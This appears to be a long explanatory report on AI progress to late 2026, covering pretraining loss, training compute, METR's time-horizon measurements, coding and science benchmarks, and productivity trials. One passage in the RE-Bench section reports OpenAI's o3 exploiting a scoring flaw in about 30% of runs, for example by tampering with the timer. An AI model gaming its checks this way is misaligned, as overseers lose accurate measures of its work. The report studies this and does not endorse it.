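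GPT-4.5's lower loss still helped. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which also lacked reasoning, although the difference in loss looks tiny. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 40.5%, while GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 means 41.6%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to the newsletter thezvi, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics once loss reached about 0.76.

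The chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether larger runs or better methods caused the recent fall. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could have lowered the loss without making the models better in general. OpenAI acknowledged that the test set was small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which may distort comparisons across that change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement.

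According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, an unreleased Anthropic model from November also had much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score was much higher than Claude Fable 5.2's. Pretraining and capability were therefore improving together again at both companies by late 2026.

### Anthropic's training compute in 2026

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

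Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than half of the 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5. Yet every 2026 Claude model that Epoch AI had scored by the end of July reached at least 152 on the ECI, at least 14 points above GPT-4.5. If the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, better methods must have produced all of that gain and also made up for the lower compute.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that the word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without enormous training runs, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's best models.

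McCandlish concluded that training compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected. He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as efficient, but it had also been asking since June for regulation to start at 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

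### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at these causes is an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and conducted about 15 interviews. The newsletter thezvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

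METR's conclusion applies only to the speed-up in progress. Training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributing as much as before. If compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and its contribution stayed constant, a doubling of the total rate would mean that methods contributed three times as much as before and compute's share fell from a half to a quarter.

The causes of particular jumps are harder to establish. Claude Mythos scored far above the previous trend in early 2026. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that more training compute was another likely factor. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that the increase in compute was unusually large and that Anthropic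 could not sustain it. METR's later finding makes this a poor explanation for the year as a whole, but a larger training run may still explain much of Mythos's improvement.

Outsiders can't check METR's finding about compute. METR saw Anthropic's training compute and its records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, which depended on redacted material, and to disclose that dependence. McCandlish wrote on X that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

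METR also says in its summary that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagreed about them. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if AECI relies too much on tasks with checkable answers. Its finding on compute still deserves considerable weight because METR has no evident reason to favour Anthropic and had far better access than anyone else, though readers have to take the finding on trust.

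### Compute as an input to better methods

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use compute. In 2024, for example, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so developers also have to test promising ideas at a scale that smaller competitors can't afford. Kaplan accepts that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

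If AI systems now do much of the work behind Anthropic's faster progress, more chips could also produce better methods faster, because that work runs on inference compute. This could happen even if no single training run grew.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also speeds up the discovery of better methods. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The model therefore implies that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth halved, progress would halve as well, including the part that seems to come from better methods.

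Their data can't confirm this, because anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit equally well. METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the model if compute means training compute, since capability growth sped up at Anthropic while growth in training compute did not. The finding would fit the model better if the compute for experiments and AI research assistants had grown faster over the same year. METR saw figures for some of this spending, but the public version of its assessment doesn't give enough information to tell whether that happened.

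## Coding: from completing lines to finishing day-long tasks

In 2021, the best coding models succeeded about a third of the time at writing a short function from a description. Five years later, the leading models could fix nearly every problem in a well-known test drawn from real software projects, and complete self-contained tasks that take a skilled programmer a working day or more. The few careful trials have produced conflicting results on how much this helps working programmers.

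### HumanEval and short functions

OpenAI published the benchmark HumanEval in 2021 together with Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description, such as "return only positive numbers in the list". The model writes the rest, and the answer counts only if it passes every test, of which there are about eight per problem on average. The developers wrote the problems by hand because solutions to existing problems were on the web.

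GPT-3 solved none of the problems. A Codex model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 29% on the first attempt. Since Codex was much smaller than the full GPT-3, the gain came from the data. GPT-4, with about 67 times GPT-3's training compute, scored 67% in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 92% in June 2024, which left little room to compare newer models.

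Some of the answers that passed HumanEval's tests were wrong. In 2023, researchers released HumanEval+, which has the same problems but 80 times as many tests, and the score of one version of GPT-4 fell from 88% to 76%.

### SWE-bench and real software projects

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can change a large existing program. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each task, the model receives the project's code from before a developer fixed a problem, along with the original report of that problem. It has to find the relevant files and edit them. A script then runs the developer's tests for the real fix and checks that everything that worked before still works. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 2% of the tasks.

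Some reports were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI therefore paid 93 programmers to screen the tasks and in August 2024 released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how scores rose. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) is the source for most of them and mixes developers' own results with independent ones.

| Model | Date | SWE-bench Verified | Training compute (FLOP) |
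|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 33% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 49% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62% | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 38% | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72.5% | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 95.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 96.2% | |
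| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% | |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out in the same week. GPT-4.5 used about six times as much training compute but scored 24 points lower. The two companies connected their models to different software for searching and editing files, which affects scores, but probably not by that much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also received more reinforcement learning on coding.

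Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 scores and found that the odds of solving a task grew 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, a 50% chance of success would rise to 85% after one year and 97% after two.

A score of 97% overstates what models can do in a real project. The programmers who screened the tasks judged that 91% of the fixes would take less than an hour. The solutions are also public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 after auditing 138 tasks that models often failed. The company found that at least 59% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

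Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers should fail many of them, yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in the benchmark. It may have inferred some unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but it probably also memorised some answers.

Project maintainers reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and rejected about half of them for poor code quality or broken project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

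Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average fix changes 107 lines of code across four files. To limit leaks into training data, Scale AI chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code and kept other tasks private, including some from start-ups' own software. The best model at release, GPT-5, solved 23% of the public tasks. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%. On the older SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by about one point, so that benchmark no longer separates the best models.

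### RE-Bench and a day of research engineering

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, has seven tasks in machine learning engineering, each long enough to fill a working day. One task is to make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its result. Scores are on a continuous scale, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of a strong solution prepared by METR's experts. METR also recorded 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours for each attempt.

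The best models of late 2024 scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the models when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts. The models wrote and tested code very quickly but gained less from additional time.

Models can also reach measurable goals by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the model exploited a flaw in the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. It did so in under 1% of runs on METR's other main set of tasks, where models usually couldn't see the scoring code.

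### How METR measures a time horizon

METR compares models from the whole period by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines RE-Bench with a larger set of software tasks called HCAST and 66 new short ones. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds.

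METR first times people on the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff review runs that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

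probability of success = σ(k × log₂(H ÷ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, H is the time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply that k is about 0.4, so the model should succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and about 40% of ten-hour tasks. It would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes.

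The horizon measures difficulty. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

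### From two seconds to more than 16 hours

The table gives METR's estimates beside training compute. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and recalculated many older results, so values from different versions can differ by a third or more.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 3.1 × 10^23 |
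| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
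| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Later values confirm the faster pace. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months.

Training compute explains the early growth in time horizons better than the later growth. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compute rose 11,000-fold and the horizon 120-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon about 15 times as long as GPT-4's with only 1.6 times the compute. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the increase in horizons to greater reliability, better reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks trains these abilities directly.

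*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range, while the gains of 2025 were mostly above it.

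### Why the time horizon is becoming hard to use

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model fails many of the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR first estimated the horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate after correcting a mistake in the curve fitting. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

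The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing people on tasks that last for days is expensive, and few real tasks of that length are self-contained enough to give to someone unfamiliar with the project.

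By November, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress that is getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, so people have to mark the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on these tasks than on coding, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

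Some critics think the measure has always been a poor one. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that the supposed ceiling on what METR can measure disappears if a higher success rate is required. The objection is fair, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour, well within METR's range.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumes that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, which implies that its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 80% horizon was about an eleventh of the 50% horizon. These models could do some very long tasks but failed on many short ones, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what someone can safely delegate.

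Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people METR timed was small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes are penalized in only a few. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. They probably affect the level of the horizon more than its growth, because METR tested every model on the same tasks.

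Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the tasks agents can complete are much shorter in real work than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these figures suggests that the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The implied doubling time of about five months is close to METR's trend, but both task lengths are far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

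Much of the difference in level may arise because METR's contractors see each project for the first time, while OpenAI's estimates concern its own staff's work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same problems. Dividing 12 hours by those factors gives 40 minutes to 2.4 hours, in line with the OpenAI figures.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of data. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period for fitting a trend, but if the difference persists, forecasts based on time horizons will greatly overestimate what models can reliably do at work.

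### Why code responded so well

Programmers had already put a great deal of code online, much of it with explanations, bug reports and a history of every change. OpenAI could draw on 54 million public projects for the 12-billion-parameter Codex. Pretraining on such text teaches a model what programs look like, and the histories contain millions of examples of a problem followed by its solution.

Tests can also check code automatically, which makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning. This training works only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. Codex solved 29% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, but about 70% with 100 attempts at each. It could therefore already solve many problems that it usually failed on a single attempt, and training against tests can make such successes more frequent.

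Tests cost little to run and finish in seconds or minutes, so developers can have a model make millions of attempts. They can also turn old bug fixes into training tasks, much as SWE-bench uses them for test questions. As Newsroom America points out, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Tests check only part of what programmers want. Training a model to pass them doesn't directly reward code that others can easily read and maintain, which helps explain why maintainers reject so many fixes that pass the tests.

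Marcus credits many of the recent gains to conventional software around the models, such as programs that run code and verify results. These tools do help, because a model that can run tests can correct its mistakes before it submits an answer. But GPT-4 gained much less from them than later models did, so much of the improvement must also come from training.

### Trials with working programmers

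The largest trials found that an early coding assistant made programmers more productive. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, covers three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large manufacturer. Each company gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. Across the three trials, using Copilot raised completed pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project) by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

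METR found the opposite in early 2025, in a trial where tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

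The trials differ in several ways that could produce opposite results. METR's developers knew their projects well, so they had little to gain from a model's general knowledge and often had to correct code that broke unwritten rules. They accepted fewer than half of the model's suggestions. Many of the developers in the company trials were newer to their jobs. The company trials also counted pull requests, which a programmer can increase by making each one smaller. METR measured hours spent on tasks that the developers had chosen before they knew whether AI would be allowed.

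The models available to METR's developers far outscored the early Copilot on tests, but this changed the comparison less than the scores might suggest. A model with a time horizon of an hour on unfamiliar tasks can still slow down an expert who could do the same work in ten minutes.

In August 2025, METR began repeating its trial with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk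 doing by hand.

One way round this problem is to let everyone use AI but vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model. They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which were released about five months apart. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The goal was easy to measure, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary work. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't measure AI's total effect.

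## Science questions: from school tests to expert examinations

In 2020, the best language models answered fewer than half the questions correctly on a test compiled from school, university and professional exams. By late 2026, the leading models scored near the maximum on that test and on a much harder one, and one model had scored 74% on an exam that specialists designed to be too hard for AI. These scores are good evidence that models know a great deal of science and can reason about it. They are weaker evidence of how well models can do laboratory work, and they don't measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

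### MMLU and existing exam questions

MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark from September 2020, consists of questions written for people. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the American medical licensing examination. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated an expert score of about 90%, using the score of a 95th-percentile test-taker where they could find one, such as 87% for the medical questions, and educated guesses for other subjects.

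GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. It could state the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Later models scored above 90%, around the estimated expert level, which left little room to compare them.

### GPQA and the limits of web search

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023. They wanted questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. Specialists who had or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from different fields got 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

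Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to answer correctly and outsiders tended to get wrong. Because the questions were chosen this way, the original specialists' scores on them aren't a fair baseline. OpenAI later asked other people with doctorates to answer the same questions, and they scored about 70%.

The question below has the form of a GPQA question, though it is easier than most and does not come from the benchmark. It is about spin, a property of particles that always gives either "up" or "down" when measured along a chosen axis.

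> A beam consists of spin-½ atoms that all point up along the vertical axis. One device measures each atom's spin along an axis tilted 60° from the vertical, and lets every atom continue. A second device measures spin along the vertical axis. What fraction of the atoms does it find pointing up?
>
> A. 100%  B. 75%  C. 62.5%  D. 56.25%

A web search quickly turns up the relevant rule. An atom that points up along one axis has a probability of cos²(θ/2) of pointing up along another axis at an angle θ, which is three-quarters for 60°. The rule must be applied twice, because the first measurement changes the atoms, leaving three-quarters of them up and one-quarter down along the tilted axis. At the second device, three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second point up, so the answer is ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼, or 62.5%. Someone who applies the rule only once will choose B.

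Many explanations of such experiments describe a first device that blocks the atoms pointing down, and a searcher who copies that calculation gets D. They need to understand the physics well enough to notice that this experiment is different.

### How guessing distorts early scores

Early GPQA scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI measured 28% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 26% for Meta's Llama 2-70B. These scores would show almost no progress before 2023, although models had improved greatly since GPT-2.

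Small differences between scores near 25%, the average from guessing, mean little. In a single pass through 198 questions, a model guessing at random would score between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time. GPT-4 scored 31%, at the top of that range. A few models scored as low as 13%, well below chance, probably because they often failed to state an answer in the required form.

In its forecasts, Epoch AI corrects for chance by rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero. For a test with four options, the formula is:

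adjusted score = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

Adjusting for guessing lowers GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond from 31% to 8%. On MMLU, it lowers GPT-2's score from 32.4% to 10% and GPT-3's from 43.9% to 25%, so GPT-3's lead was much larger than in the original scores. The adjusted scores still include some lucky guesses, because a model that can rule out two of the four options has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and the adjustment assumes one in four.

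### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions, and the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The final version has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are in mathematics and 27% are in physics, chemistry, biology or medicine. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

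According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question qualified if at most one got it right. About 13,000 questions qualified, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped choose the final set. The organisers also looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it. People then checked these questions and removed any whose answers were easy to find, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025).

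The organisers had used GPT-4o and o1 to reject questions, which lowered both models' first scores. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could have earned nearly 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the organisers had not used to select questions, scored 13.4% on those without images. Some of the early improvement therefore came from testing models that had no role in the selection.

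The table combines Epoch AI's GPQA results with HLE scores from several sources, including the organisers' 2026 Nature paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GPQA adjusted for guessing | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 31% | 8% | |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 48% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 55% | 40% | 4.1% |
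| o1 (December 2024) | 76% | 68% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 85% | 80% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | | | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | | | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | | | 74.2% with tools |

Between o1 and GPT-5, scores on GPQA rose by only nine points while scores on HLE tripled. In early 2025, HLE's organisers thought models might pass 50% by the end of the year. The record was still just short of that in February 2026, at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Five months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

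Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, so its result is not directly comparable with scores achieved without them. Web search can supply facts the model lacks, and a program for running calculations can prevent arithmetic mistakes. The questions have also been public since 2025, so a search may now find discussions of them.

The organisers published no human score for the whole exam, and no single person could have the knowledge to do well on all of it. Live Science puts experts at around 90% in their own fields. That figure is probably too high, given how often experts disagreed with the official answers.

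### Wrong and disputed answers

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later had outside experts examine 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and then had experts examine a new sample of 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. If all of those answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

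A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed on about 18% of them, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted. The organisers argued that a single reviewer can easily be mistaken. In some cases, another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Other answers came from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders could not easily verify. These points fairly defend individual questions, but an answer that other specialists can't confirm is a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

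The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in Artificial Analysis's tests in October 2026, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 37%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Because the set was refined, many of the remaining errors are likely to be the models' mistakes rather than faults in the questions. But HLE-Diamond scores can't extend the trend from the original exam, because their question sets differ.

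GPQA Diamond has fewer bad questions, but they matter more because scores are so high. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the 198 questions are invalid, or about 10 to 20. The top score LabIndex lists, 94.3%, corresponds to about 11 wrong answers, so GPQA Diamond can no longer show which of the best models knows more science.

### Recall, reasoning and exposure

A single score combines results from two kinds of question. Some, such as how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, can be answered only by someone who knows a particular fact. Others, like the question about spin, depend mainly on applying familiar principles correctly.

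DeepSeek-V3 scored 57% on GPQA Diamond, and its reasoning version, R1, scored 72%. R1's extra reinforcement learning probably added few scientific facts, so most of the 15-point gain must have come from better use of what V3 already knew. Similarly, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini scored up to 77%, while the larger GPT-4.5 scored 69%, even though GPQA scores generally rise with training compute.

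Reasoning models also did better on HLE when they wrote longer answers, up to about 16,000 tokens, but accuracy fell beyond that length. Models probably write the most on questions they can't solve, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that too much reasoning lowers accuracy.

High scores could also come from training on the test questions or on close copies of them. MMLU is especially vulnerable because its questions were online before the benchmark existed. HLE's organisers keep a private set of questions to check for this, and they separately list models released after the exam became public.

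Artificial Analysis redesigned its overall index in October 2026 to give 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 concludes that public questions had inflated some models' scores. That is plausible, but part of the wider gap may reflect a real difference in ability, because the new index also gave more weight to long practical tasks.

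Models that do well on expert questions can still fail some easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

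### Questions about laboratory work

Each GPQA question supplies all the information needed and four possible answers, one of them correct. A scientist with a failed experiment has to work out what went wrong without a list of options. ProtocolQA comes closer to this situation. The test-taker reads faulty written instructions for a biology experiment and a description of the disappointing result, then has to say how to fix the procedure.

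For example, instructions for purifying DNA on a silica filter might say to wash the filter with water. Water releases DNA from silica, so the wash would carry away almost all of the DNA. Washing with an ethanol solution instead fixes the problem. In a multiple-choice version, an option that mentioned ethanol would draw attention to the faulty step. The open-ended version requires the model to find that step and propose a fix without such a hint, though marking the answers takes more judgement.

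LitQA consists of questions about findings in recent biology papers, while BixBench requires a complete analysis of biological data. In 2025, Epoch AI saw steady progress on open-ended ProtocolQA and LitQA but no clear progress yet on BixBench, which was new at the time.

All of these tests take place on a computer. A model can do well on ProtocolQA without being able to notice contamination in a dish or handle a delicate sample. Written instructions also leave out much of what an experienced technician knows.

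### Guessing when the answer is unknown

GPQA scores a wrong answer the same as a blank one, so a model should always guess. In research, a confident wrong answer can waste weeks of work. The main score of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, therefore subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero when a model declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the benchmark's 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which an AI agent generated from academic and industrial sources.

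Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models tested, at 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%. It therefore answered about 41% of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

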